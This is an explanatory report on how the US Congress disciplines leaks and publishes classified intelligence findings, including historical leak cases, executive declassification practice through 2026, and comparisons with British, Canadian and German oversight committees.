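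Section 8 sets penalties specifically for leaks. If the Senate's ethics committee finds a significant breach, it must report to the Senate and recommend a response, such as censure, removal from a committee or expulsion. For staff, it can recommend dismissal or punishment for contempt. According to Raiford, another bill before the same Congress would have made leaking a crime for the new intelligence committee's employees and automatically suspended any committee member who leaked.

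Section 8 requires the ethics committee to investigate a leak only if the secret concerns "lawful intelligence activities" and the intelligence committee has decided not to disclose it. On a literal reading, this duty would not apply to a senator who exposed an illegal program or revealed a secret on which the intelligence committee had never voted.

That defense would be risky, because other rules have no such exception. Section 8 forbids members of the intelligence committee to disclose a secret before the committee has voted. *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2017) forbids the Senate committee's members and staff to reveal classified material "in whole or in part or by way of summary", except as the rules allow. A senator who warns the public about a secret, as Wyden has done, must therefore avoid saying anything that colleagues could call a summary. The ban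 also covers "committee sensitive" material, which need not be classified. A breach is grounds for referral to the ethics committee, though the chair and vice chair must first notify the party leaders.

### Oaths and staff agreements

The secrecy oath for all representatives dates from 1995 and covers classified information "received in the course of my service". It allows disclosures under the House's rules, so a vote to publish under clause 11(g) doesn't break it. The House Intelligence Committee had adopted a similar oath a few years earlier, after attempts to put one into law failed, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1993 some members tried unsuccessfully to require an oath from everyone in both chambers who wanted access to classified information. The Congressional Record publishes the names of representatives who have sworn the oath. Its index, *Classified Information*,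 shows four such lists between February and June 2026.

Staff make broader promises of secrecy than members do. Employees of the Senate Intelligence Committee must agree in writing and under oath to follow its secrecy rules during and after their employment. They may not discuss even the committee's procedures with outsiders without its permission. If an employee breaks the rules, the committee can dismiss them immediately and stop sponsoring their security clearance.

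Elsewhere in Congress, the response depends on the chamber. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate's security office investigates suspected violations by staff and can refer deliberate ones to the ethics committee, the Justice Department or both. In the House, the Sergeant at Arms investigates, but the member or committee chair who employs the aide usually decides the penalty, which can range from a written reprimand to dismissal. An aide who leaked with the boss's approval might have little to fear from this process, though prosecutors could still bring charges.

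### Michael Harrington and Chile

In April 1974, CIA director William Colby told a House Armed Services subcommittee in closed session about the agency's work against Salvador Allende, the elected Chilean president whom the military had overthrown the year before. Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat, had urged the subcommittee to call Colby but was not a member of it. To read the transcript, he had to sign a pledge not to reveal classified information to any unauthorized person.

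Harrington gave his account in an article that a colleague placed in the Congressional Record (*Michael J. Harrington*, 1975). He first asked the subcommittee's chairman, Lucien Nedzi, what he planned to do. Nedzi replied that he had taken the testimony and that the information was secret. Other chairmen were sympathetic but thought the matter was another committee's business. In July Harrington wrote to the heads of the House and Senate foreign policy committees, telling them that a White House committee had authorized about $11 million between 1962 and 1973 to keep Allende from winning office and then to "destabilize" his government. In a letter that year, he called the existing oversight system "illusory".

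In September Seymour Hersh obtained a copy of one of the letters, and *The New York Times* published the story. Harrington denied that he or his office was the source, but he had asked a friend at *The Washington Post* for advice, on the understanding that the friend would not publish anything. When Nedzi's subcommittee questioned Harrington, its members made clear that "unauthorized" people included other members of Congress, so by their reading he had broken his pledge as soon as he told his colleagues.

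Nothing more happened for months, until the *Times* reported in June 1975 that Nedzi had known about CIA assassination plots for more than a year and had done nothing. Five days later the Armed Services Committee voted to bar Harrington from its files. By his account, it met without a quorum and did not tell him, and a narrow majority of the full committee later confirmed the ban. Harrington thought the committee wanted to shift attention away from Nedzi. The timing supports him, although the *Times* had also published its Chile story nine months earlier without the committee barring him.

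A member filed a complaint in September. The House Ethics Committee (2024) records that it voted 7 to 2 to investigate, then dismissed the complaint 7 to 3 on November 6 because the information had not been properly classified. It therefore did not have to decide whether a member may break a promise of secrecy to expose official misconduct. Four weeks later, Church published the Senate's own study of covert action in Chile.

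### Later cases

Sometimes investigators cannot find the leaker. In February 1976 the House voted 269 to 115 to investigate how the Pike Committee's report had reached the press. The ethics committee concluded that the leak came from the legislative branch but could not say who was responsible. The reporter refused to answer the committee's questions, but it recommended no sanction against him.

Members can also say that they learned the secret elsewhere. In 1988, House Speaker Jim Wright publicly criticized what he described as secret CIA efforts to provoke unrest in Nicaragua. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wright Denies Breaking House Rules*, he told the ethics committee that he had relied on public information. To check this, investigators needed to know what the intelligence committee had been told, and that committee voted unanimously to give them limited access to its files and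 staff.

StrategyPage's *Selective Secrets* (2006) reports that Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, had to give up his seat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after investigators traced a leak about the Iran-Contra affair to him. In that scandal, the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. The article is hostile to Leahy, so its account of why he left deserves some caution.

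The House's new oath faced an early test in March 1995. Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accused the CIA of covering up the murders in Guatemala of an American and of another American's husband. In a letter to the White House, he alleged that a paid CIA informant had ordered both killings. The CIA's acting director, William Studeman, called the cover-up accusation "completely false and utterly irresponsible", according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). By April 5 the Senate Intelligence Committee was examining the CIA's payments in Guatemala at its *Hearing on Guatemala* (1995).

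Torricelli insisted that he had kept his oath. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, he said he had confirmed with the Intelligence Committee that he had never received classified information about Guatemala or taken part in classified briefings on it. He had also consulted the Democratic leader, Richard Gephardt, before writing to the president.

But Torricelli's assurance about committee briefings did not settle whether he had broken the oath, because he had another source, a State Department official named Richard Nuccio. The oath covers secrets that members receive in the course of their service, which could include what an official tells a representative in private.

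He fought off an attempt to remove him from the committee, according to Lippman of *The Washington Post*. Nuccio received a reprimand and lost his clearance, which threatened his career in government. The CIA also fired some of its officials.

### Do the penalties depend on what a leak exposed?

Harrington, Wright and Torricelli all drew attention to what they considered official misconduct, and Leahy's leak also concerned a scandal. None of these cases is a clear example of a leak meant to win an argument or please a reporter, so it is hard to tell whether Congress treats leaks about misconduct or scandal more leniently.

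The members' defenses suggest that motive mattered little. Harrington escaped punishment because of a flaw in the classification, Wright said his information was public, and Torricelli denied receiving the secret through his committee. None of these defenses depended on the ethics committee accepting that exposing wrongdoing justified a leak. Nuccio, who had passed on information about two alleged murders, still lost his clearance.

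Harrington complained that Congress tolerated some leaks and punished others according to who benefited. He quoted the columnist Jack Anderson, who said he had "no difficulty getting secrets out of that committee", referring to the Armed Services Committee, which had barred Harrington. Harrington was not neutral, but the House did punish other offenses more readily. Between 1975 and 1984 it expelled one member and censured four, for offenses that included bribery, fraud and sexual relationships with teenage pages. The ethics committee's list for those years includes two investigations of leaked secrets, and neither led to a formal penalty.

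### The case for strict discipline

When one member leaks, the executive may withhold information from everyone, including members who kept their promises. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican and former FBI agent on the House Intelligence Committee, said that briefers are often afraid to testify honestly because they do not trust Congress to keep quiet (Axios, *Leaks are a problem*, 2025).

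A member who leaks alone also makes a decision that Section 8 and clause 11(g) leave to a committee, and may not have heard the best arguments against publication. If the chambers punished leaks reliably, presidents would have less excuse to withhold secrets from Congress. Officials might also more readily accept a committee's vote to publish as a considered decision.

The executive can penalize a member for leaking before the chamber does, by withholding classified information. In 1992 the House Republican leader, Robert Michel, asked for an ethics investigation of Henry Gonzalez, a Democratic committee chairman, over unauthorized disclosures. In *Resolution Calling for an Ethics Probe of Chairman Gonzalez*, Michel (1992) told the House that he had written privately to the speaker more than two months earlier and received no response. Attorney General William Barr had also told the speaker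 that the administration must stop giving Gonzalez classified information, although the House had not yet investigated him.

### Limits on sharing since 2025

Barr's restriction applied to one member, but in June 2025 the Trump administration planned to restrict all of Congress. On June 21 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said they had been "obliterated". Two days later the Defense Intelligence Agency's first damage assessment went onto CAPNET, a system for sharing classified information with Congress. The next afternoon, CNN and then *The New York Times* reported that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months.

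Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025) reports that the administration decided to post less on CAPNET and that the FBI opened an investigation. Officials reasonably complained that the leak might mislead readers, because one agency had written the assessment within a day, mainly from satellite photos, and had expressed low confidence in the findings.

The case for blaming Congress was weaker. An unnamed official told Axios that information leaked almost as soon as it reached CAPNET, and House Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Democrats. But Good Morning America (2025) noted that the administration had not publicly alleged that the leak came from CAPNET. It was unclear how much information the administration would hold back. Jim Himes, the House Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, called the leak unacceptable but said that "unsubstantiated speculation"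 did not justify cutting off Congress. Houlahan (2025), a Democratic representative from Pennsylvania, insisted in a June 26 letter that the law still required the administration to keep the committees informed.

In January 2026 officials again cited the risk of leaks, this time to explain why they had not told Congress before American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the White House had briefed some congressional leaders only after the operation began, and that Trump said Congress "has a tendency to leak". When a senator pressed him, Rubio also gave a practical reason, that the raid depended on several conditions coming together at the right moment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*.

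Some news organizations learned of the raid in advance, and Newsday reported that Rubio credited them with not publishing what they knew. If the administration had not notified Congress beforehand, as it said, Congress was probably not the news organizations' source. Telling more people could still have increased the risk of a leak.

On April 30, 2026, Republicans Pat Fallon of Texas and Rick Crawford, the House Intelligence Committee's chairman, introduced the *Stop Telling other People Resolution* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require members who receive classified information, and staff with clearances, to complete training in every Congress on how to protect secrets. Members who missed the deadline would lose access until they finished, and staff would lose it until 180 days after they finished. The House sent the proposal to its administration committee.

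Houlahan, a Democrat, had requested similar training for all members in September 2024, and her party later proposed adding it to the House rules. Training could prevent careless disclosures, such as a member repeating a classified detail in an interview. It would do less to prevent deliberate ones, since Harrington had already signed a secrecy pledge and Torricelli had already sworn the House oath before their disputes began.

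## Why can the executive reveal secrets more freely than Congress?

The executive can reveal secrets more freely because presidents write most of the classification rules and the government seldom punishes officials who leak. Congress gave itself slower procedures, with penalties for members who ignore them. In the 1976 floor debate, Senator James Abourezk, who had tried to amend Section 8, complained that the new intelligence committee would be "saddled with formal procedures", while the president could declassify "in an ad hoc manner as it suits his political needs". According to the blog Point of Order, which quotes his remarks, nobody else in the debate raised a constitutional objection to Section 8.

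### Two ways to release one memo

A president who wants the public to read the Secret memo about a failed spy satellite can publish it the same day. PolitiFact quotes the secrecy specialist Steven Aftergood as saying that a president does not have to follow "any procedures other than those that he himself has prescribed", and can change those. Nuclear secrets are the main exception, because their secrecy comes from a statute.

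| | The executive | The Senate Intelligence Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start | The president, or an official with authority to declassify | Any member of the committee |
| Who else has a say | Nobody, if the president decides. The Director of National Intelligence must consult the agency that produced the memo. | A majority of the committee, the two party leaders, the president and possibly the full Senate |
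| Shortest time | The same day | About a week, if the executive wants the memo kept secret |
| Status afterward | Unclassified | Public but still classified |
| Telling a reporter anonymously instead | Common, and seldom punished | Against the committee's rules |

Officials below the president have more rules to follow, but some of them can also decide alone. Under Obama's order, an agency head may release information that still qualifies as classified in exceptional cases where the public interest outweighs the need to protect it. Section 8 requires a committee majority to make a similar judgment, then lets the president and possibly the full Senate review it.

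The public interest is not part of the original decision to classify. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out that officials may classify a document even when the benefits of disclosure plainly outweigh the harm. The public's interest in informed debate therefore counts only later, if an official chooses to consider it.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a president is one person and a committee needs a majority to act. But the Senate chose to require consultation with party leaders and a vote of the full Senate if the president objects, and it could change both requirements without the president's consent.

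### Plants, leaks and "pleaks"

Officials also give secrets to reporters without declassifying them. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the law professor David Pozen (2013) placed these disclosures on a scale according to how far the president has approved them. At one end is the "plant", which the president or a close aide makes or orders. At the other is the true leak, such as Edward Snowden's, which nobody in authority wanted. Pozen argued that most anonymous disclosures fall between the two, and he called them "pleaks". For example, a senior diplomat might have her department's permission to discuss a subject with reporters, although nobody has approved what she tells them.

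Planted leaks date back to at least 1798, when President John Adams gave Congress papers about a diplomatic dispute with France, expecting them to reach the public and build support for war.

An administration might prefer an anonymous disclosure to an official one. In 2012, newspapers quoted unnamed officials about CIA drone strikes in Yemen, a program whose existence was classified. Several reported that Yemen's government had consented. Pozen did not know who had authorized these conversations, but he reasoned that if the White House had, it could justify the strikes to Americans without having to answer questions about civilian deaths, and Yemen's leaders could avoid admitting their part. An anonymous disclosure also leaves an agency legally free to refuse to confirm or deny that it has records on the subject.

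A committee that votes to publish lacks this flexibility, because publishing under its own name amounts to official acknowledgment. Ford's advisers feared that kind of acknowledgment in 1975.

### Why the government seldom punishes leaks

Members of Congress also leak, but the little evidence available suggests that the executive leaks more. Pozen cites an unpublished Senate Intelligence Committee study that found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers in the first half of 1986 and attributed 9 percent of them to Congress. In a Harvard survey from the same decade, 42 percent of the current and former senior officials who responded said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. The survey had no question specifically about classified information, and only half of its recipients replied.

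The government prosecutes very few leaks. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act became law in 1917, eight of them under Obama. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies reported an average of 37 suspected leaks a year to the Justice Department, which investigated about one in seven.

The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to identify and that a trial might reveal more secrets. Pozen found this inadequate for several reasons:

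- Often only a few senior officials knew the secret, which should make the source easier to find.
- A 1980 law lets judges protect classified evidence at trial.
- Agencies can discipline employees without any trial. Yet when Pozen requested records, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found none of administrative penalties for suspected leaks to the media.
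- President Clinton vetoed a bill in 2000 that would have made it a crime to disclose any classified information knowingly and willfully. He warned that it might discourage officials from legitimate press briefings.

Pozen argues that presidents benefit from a government that leaks. If prosecutors pursued every unauthorized disclosure, readers would assume that the remaining anonymous stories came from the White House, and planted stories would lose much of their value. Strict enforcement could also embarrass senior officials. A special prosecutor's investigation into who revealed the identity of the CIA officer Valerie Plame led to the 2007 conviction of Lewis Libby, Vice President Cheney's chief of staff, for perjury, obstruction of justice and false statements. A reporter, Judith Miller, spent 85 days in jail during the investigation.

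The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) replied that Pozen had underestimated the obstacles to stopping leaks. Sagar thought legal and technological limits, together with strong public feeling, had left the executive unable and unwilling to stop them.

The lack of internal discipline is Pozen's best evidence, because the difficulty of criminal trials cannot explain it. But some agencies had not answered his requests, and he acknowledged that he could not directly establish what many of the people involved intended. He also wrote just as prosecutions were rising, so his count may be a poor guide to the risks officials face now. Even if Sagar is right about the cause, officials who leak to influence a debate have had much less to fear than the formal rules suggest.

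### What the administration released in 2026

Formal declassification can be just as selective as leaking. In April 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released investigative files from the whistleblower case that led to Trump's first impeachment. The files accompanied the Atkinson transcripts. Her office's (ODNI) announcement, *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), described a "coordinated effort" by intelligence officials to manufacture the basis for the impeachment.

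Readers could compare that accusation with the documents, which is an advantage over an anonymous leak. But Gabbard's office chose which documents to release and told the public what they proved. Her office also reviewed the transcripts in only 17 days, while the surveillance court's March ruling stayed secret despite Cotton and Warner's request. The contrast shows how much the timing depends on what the executive wants, though it does not prove a political motive, since a ruling on current surveillance may well be more sensitive than testimony from 2019.

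Gabbard's successor received even broader permission. In June Trump appointed Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as acting director. On June 22 Himes and Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, warned Pulte not to use a temporary post to make lasting decisions about declassification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*). On July 1 Trump told reporters that Pulte would be there for perhaps a month or two, and that he had told Pulte, "You can declassify whatever you want."

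Four months before the midterm elections, Trump was asked about declassifying records on the 2020 election and said he had told Pulte that he could release them, according to Reuters' *Trump urges acting spy chief to declassify records, including on 2020 election* (2026). NBC News had just reported that a White House task force was collecting thousands of pages, mostly on that election, and planned to declassify some in ways that could support Trump's false claims of fraud.

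Former intelligence officials were alarmed. One said in Defense One's *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (2026) that people thinking of helping American intelligence might now go to the British or another service instead. Goldwater gave a similar warning in 1975 about publication by Congress. The same official said that Pulte would break the law if he declassified other agencies' intelligence. That seems too broad, because Pulte would violate Obama's order only if he skipped the required consultation, and Trump could change the order.

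### Answering half a secret

A selective release puts legislators who know the rest in a difficult position. Suppose officials tell a newspaper that the intelligence agencies believe a foreign government is close to building a new weapon, but do not mention that one agency disagreed. A senator on the intelligence committee has read the dissent. The committee's rules forbid her to describe it, and she may not be able to confirm even the part the newspaper published.

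A senator who knows of classified dissent can say that the public account is incomplete, but officials can then ask her for evidence, knowing that she is not allowed to give it. She could reveal the dissent on the Senate floor without risking prosecution, but she might lose her committee seat, while the officials who planted the story run no comparable risk.

She could also request a Section 8 vote on the missing passage. Her argument would be stronger than usual, since the president would have to explain why the dissent was too dangerous to publish when the conclusion was not. But the committee would need about a week even if everyone moved quickly, and by then Congress might already have voted on whatever the story was meant to influence. In 2018 the Democrats' reply to the Nunes memo came out 22 days after the memo.

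### The case for presidential discretion

Someone has to speak for the country abroad, and a president can do so faster and more consistently than a committee. In a crisis, the government may need to show an adversary what it knows within hours. It may also need to do this quietly, so that the adversary can back down without public humiliation. The president can ask every agency what harm a release would do, whereas a committee may not know which source it is endangering. Unlike committee members, who each represent one state or district, the president also answers to voters nationwide.

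Selective disclosure can leave the public better informed than silence would. Max Frankel of *The New York Times* told a court in 1971 that "practically everything" the government did in foreign policy was secret, so officials could hardly explain a policy without revealing something classified. In 2026 a White House official who asked Reuters for anonymity defended the planned releases by calling Trump "the most transparent president in history".

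These are good reasons to let presidents release secrets quickly, but weaker ones for letting them alone choose which parts of a story the public hears. Voters cannot hold anyone responsible for an omission they do not know about, and an anonymous disclosure also hides who made it. Presidents in their second term will not face the voters again. Speed also matters less once the administration has made its point and the only question is whether to publish the rest.

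### A duty to tell the committees

As a modest remedy, Section 307 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Director of National Intelligence to notify both intelligence committees and the Archivist of the United States after declassifying intelligence. Agencies would have to give the same notice when they release secrets on the grounds that the public interest outweighs the need to protect them.

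In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee says it has "historically not received timely notice" of such decisions. It directs officials to notify it immediately in writing and to include a copy of whatever they have declassified. Instructions in a committee report do not have the force of law, but agencies have reason to follow them when the same committee oversees their budgets.

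If officials had formally declassified the conclusion about the weapon, a copy would show the senator in the example above exactly what she could discuss, and her colleagues could see what was missing. But she would still need the executive's consent or a Section 8 vote to reveal the dissent. As the committee describes it, Section 307 covers only two of the powers in Obama's order. It would not cover anonymous briefings, and it does not mention releases by the president.

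The same report shows that Congress still depends on executive review, even to release its own papers. The Church Committee's archived records became eligible for release in October 2026, 50 years after it finished its work, but only after a declassification review. The Senate committee asked the CIA to prioritize the records and use AI tools to speed up the review.

Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on May 20, before Trump appointed Pulte, so Section 307 was not a response to the July remarks. The committee filed its report on August 5, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and there is no sign that the full Senate has voted since. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*), so the two chambers would have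 to agree on a common text.

Congress may not need a separate vote on the current intelligence bill. It passed the previous year's bill in December 2025 as one division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defense policy law, and could do the same again. If it does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and the new Congress will have to start over.

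## How do other parliaments publish findings about secret programs?

In Britain and Canada, the prime minister has the final say over what the main intelligence committee may publish. Germany's committee can publish its opinion of a secret operation without the government's consent, but it has to protect the secret facts behind that opinion. None of the three committees has a procedure like Section 8, under which a dispute with the executive can go to a vote of the full chamber. Canada's House of Commons has instead challenged the government by demanding secret documents itself.

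| | United Kingdom | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on the committee's text? | The prime minister | The prime minister | Two-thirds of the members present, who must protect secret facts |
| Can readers see the cuts? | Yes | Yes, with reasons | There is no rule on this |
| Can the executive delay publication? | Yes, with no time limit | Yes, for up to 30 sitting days | The law gives it no stage at which to do so |
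| Is a committee member immune for a speech in parliament? | Yes | No | Yes |

### Who decides what to cut?

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament has nine members drawn from the House of Commons and the House of Lords. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, each house appoints its own members, but only from people the prime minister has nominated after consulting the leader of the opposition. The members choose their own chair.

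The committee must send every report to the prime minister before it goes to Parliament, and must leave out anything the prime minister considers "prejudicial to the continued discharge of the functions" of the intelligence agencies or other security bodies. The prime minister has to consult the committee first but does not have to agree with it, and the act gives neither house a vote on the result. The test concerns only harm, so a British prime minister does not have to consider the public interest in disclosure, as an American president must when objecting under Section 8.

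In practice the committee settles most cuts with the agencies. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014), the agencies must show clearly how a passage would do damage before the committee agrees to remove it. But the committee has a weak bargaining position because it cannot threaten to publish anyway. The *Explanatory Notes* to the 2013 act describe the few exceptions that permit publication, such as when the law requires it or when the committee and the prime minister both believe it would do no harm.

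Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians is further removed from its parliament. Its members sit in the Commons or the Senate, but the *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) states that the body is not a committee of either house. The cabinet appoints the members and chair on the prime minister's recommendation, and can remove the members at any time.

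The Canadian committee also reports to the prime minister, who can order a revised version after consulting the chair, but only to prevent harm to national security, national defense or international relations, or to protect confidential legal advice and litigation papers. David McGuinty, then the committee's chair, said in a June 2021 speech reproduced on openparliament.ca that a prime minister may not remove information because it is embarrassing. But the act provides no appeal to anyone who could enforce that limit. The committee's members would know if a prime minister had ignored the limit, though they could face prosecution for showing the public the evidence.

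In Canada, the committee keeps some control over the wording of its reports. A witness said in testimony published on openparliament.ca that the prime minister requests the cuts and the committee decides how to make them. It can often replace a secret passage with a vaguer summary, which gives readers more information than a blank space would.

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, elects the members of its Parliamentary Oversight Panel from its own ranks without needing a nomination from the government. The panel deliberates in secret, and members must keep what they learn secret even after they leave. But the law that governs the panel, the *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes* (2009), makes an exception for assessments of particular events. As the law stood in January 2017, the panel could publish an assessment if two-thirds of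 the members present agreed beforehand, and any member could then publish a dissent.

A two-thirds majority is harder to reach than the simple majority that Section 8 requires, and it usually means that some of the government's own supporters must agree. But no minister can object afterward. The German rule works much better for opinions than for facts. If panel members need to describe what happened in an assessment or a dissent, they must respect the need for secrecy. The panel could therefore announce that an operation was unlawful but be unable to explain what the agency had done.

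The panel has disclosed a good deal within those limits. In July 2016 it published an assessment of the foreign intelligence service's own surveillance of embassies and other government offices of European Union and NATO partners. The panel criticized the practice and described the kinds of targets without listing them. Readers learned more than they would have from a bare warning, but they still had to trust the panel's account of the evidence.

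Bavaria's equivalent state rule, *Art. 9 Geheime Beratungen, Bewertungen, Sondervoten*, requires the votes of two-thirds of all the panel's members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

### Cuts that readers can see

A British report must state whether the prime minister has excluded anything. The committee goes further and marks each place where it has removed text, because it thinks Parliament and the public should be able to see where the gaps are. The published report is otherwise the same as the classified one. Canadian law is stricter and requires a revised report to be identified as revised and to indicate "the extent of, and the reasons for, the revisions".

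These rules make it harder to mislead readers by quietly deleting a qualification or a dissenting view. They do not help when a whole report stays secret. The British committee sends some reports only to the prime minister, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Reports* page. In Canada, the committee can tell the prime minister that it will summarize a special report in the annual report. Parliament then receives only the summary.

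Readers also cannot see what the executive kept from the committee. The British committee may examine a particular operation on its own initiative only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. Otherwise it must wait for the prime minister to ask, or rely on information the agencies volunteer. A Canadian minister can stop a review of an ongoing operation by deciding that the review would harm national security. Ministers can also withhold certain operational secrets, and the Canadian committee has no right to cabinet confidences or the identities of confidential sources. But its annual report must state how many times ministers blocked a review or refused information, so the public can at least notice if refusals become common.

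The German panel has broader access and can demand files, question intelligence officers and enter the agencies' offices at any time. The government may still refuse for compelling reasons, including the protection of its sources, but the minister responsible must explain the refusal to the panel. Two-thirds of all the panel's members can then challenge the refusal in the Federal Constitutional Court. American committees have no comparable route to court, and American judges have tended to avoid such disputes.

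### The Russia report

British law sets no deadline for the prime minister to clear a report. This became important in 2019, when the committee finished an inquiry into the threat from Russia, including attempts to influence British politics.

The committee completed its report in March and spent months agreeing on redactions with the agencies and the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. On October 17 it sent the final text to Boris Johnson. The chair, Dominic Grieve, expected an answer within about ten days, as was usual. Johnson had not answered by November 6, when Parliament dissolved for a general election, so people voted on December 12 without the report. The government said it was following the normal process and that sensitive reports took time to check.

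Johnson cleared the report soon after winning the election, but only the committee can lay its reports before Parliament, and the old committee no longer existed. The new one did not meet until July 2020. Its members rejected Chris Grayling, the government's preferred chair, and chose another Conservative, Julian Lewis, whose party expelled him from its group in the Commons that day. Six days later, on July 21, the committee published the report. It criticized the government for not seeking evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

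Nine months had passed since the text reached Johnson, more than three times as long as the slow Section 8 case in the calendar above. His power over the report's contents accounted for only the first few weeks. Most of the delay came from the slow appointment of a new committee, which also depends on the prime minister's nominations. A time limit on clearance would therefore have solved only part of the problem, though it might have brought the report out before the election.

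The committee also depends on the executive for its staff. In 2025 it complained publicly that the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, controlled the committee's office and had left it too short-staffed to do its job. A government can slow a committee's reports this way without objecting to their contents.

The Canadian act requires the prime minister to have a report presented to each house within its first 30 sitting days after the committee submits it, according to the current text published by the Parliament of Canada. Days in recess do not count, so a report submitted at the start of the summer might not appear until November. Under the German law, the government never holds the panel's text, so no deadline is needed.

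### Speaking out alone

The Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning what British members of Parliament say in Parliament, much as the Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress. In 1938 the attorney general raised the possibility of prosecuting a member, Duncan Sandys, under the Official Secrets Act because he had drafted a parliamentary question using secret information about London's air defenses. A Commons committee concluded that the act could not be used against members for what they disclosed in parliamentary proceedings. The German constitution similarly protects what members of the Bundestag say there, except for defamatory insults.

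Section 11 of the 2017 act that created Canada's intelligence committee forbids current and former members to disclose information that they obtained through the committee and that a department "is taking measures to protect". Section 12 removes their parliamentary immunity if the government prosecutes them for doing so, and lets prosecutors use their speeches in the Commons or the Senate as evidence.

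Law professor Ryan Alford challenged the rule in court because he feared it would stop members from exposing government abuses. He argued that no other British-style parliament had contemplated jailing a member for words spoken in debate, according to Narcity's *Court affirms law curbing spy watchdog members*. An Ontario judge agreed that Parliament could not restrict its members' immunity this way without amending the constitution, but the province's appeal court unanimously reversed that decision in 2024.

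On May 1, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Section 12 by eight votes to one. According to *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), a summary by the court's staff, Justice Malcolm Rowe held for the majority that Parliament's constitutional power to define its own privileges includes the power to limit them. He considered Section 12 a narrow limit because it affects only people who choose to join the committee and only the secrets they learn there.

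Rowe did set limits, which BLG's *Loose lips sink ships* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, describes. Parliament may not give itself greater privileges than the British House of Commons has. It may not use the power to undermine its own role as a legislature, for instance by abolishing its privileges. It must also respect other constitutional rules about how Parliament works, such as the right to debate in English or French.

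Justice Suzanne Côté accepted this general approach but thought Section 12 went too far. She objected that the executive would in effect decide what members could lawfully say, and that courts would then punish them for saying anything else. The law does not limit the protected information to any particular kind.

The political scientist Emmett Macfarlane defends the majority in *The Supreme Court preserves parliamentary privilege, and constitutional coherence*. He argues that parliamentary privilege exists mainly to protect Parliament as a body from the Crown and the courts, so it cannot protect members from Parliament's own decisions. This is a good answer to Alford's constitutional claim, since Parliament could repeal Section 12 next year, but it does not address Côté's practical concern. Section 11 depends on whether a department is protecting the information and does not mention whether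 it should be, so a member who exposed wrongdoing might not be able to argue in court that the government had no good reason for the secrecy.

Even a vague warning like Ron Wyden's about the Patriot Act would be risky under this rule. If a Canadian had read a secret interpretation of a law as a committee member, prosecutors might be able to treat a warning about it as a disclosure. Members of Parliament outside the committee keep their full immunity, but few of them learn classified information.

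### Accusations without names

In March 2024 the Canadian committee sent the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, its most controversial report, on foreign interference in Canadian politics. The government presented a revised version to Parliament on June 3. According to the report, intelligence suggested that some parliamentarians were knowingly or half-knowingly helping foreign states. The report did not name them, although the public badly wanted to know more.

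Opposition politicians demanded the names, which the committee's members knew but could not reveal, even in Parliament. Two party leaders with security clearances, Elizabeth May of the Greens and Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats, read the classified version. May was relieved and said she had found no list of disloyal colleagues, while Singh said he was more alarmed than before, and the public had no way to judge between their accounts.

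Judge Marie-Josée Hogue, who was already leading a public inquiry into foreign interference, also examined the committee's claims. In January 2025 she reported finding no evidence of traitors in Parliament. She also thought the committee had stated some conclusions more firmly than the intelligence justified.

Because the names were secret, voters could not act on any accusations that were right, and every member of Parliament spent months under a suspicion that nobody could specifically deny, even though some of the accusations were apparently overstated. Publishing the names in June 2024 could have been worse, because it would have tied the overstated claims to particular people who had no chance to see the evidence. Hogue's inquiry helped because someone outside the committee, with access to the same secrets, could check the committee's conclusions and publish a correction.

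### When the whole chamber demands the papers

The Canadian House of Commons can also order the government to produce documents, a much stronger power than any its intelligence committee has. In December 2009 the House demanded uncensored papers about prisoners whom Canadian soldiers had handed over to the Afghan authorities. Some of the prisoners had allegedly been tortured. The government cited national security and supplied heavily redacted copies.

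On April 27, 2010, the speaker, Peter Milliken, ruled that the House's right to order documents had no exception for national security. He gave the parties two weeks to find a way for members to see the papers without endangering secrets. If they failed, the House could move toward finding the government in contempt. Three of the four parties agreed that a small group of members would read the documents and that a panel of former judges would decide what could be made public. The government later won a majority in the House. In June 2011 it released about 4,000 pages, a small part of the collection, and ended the process.

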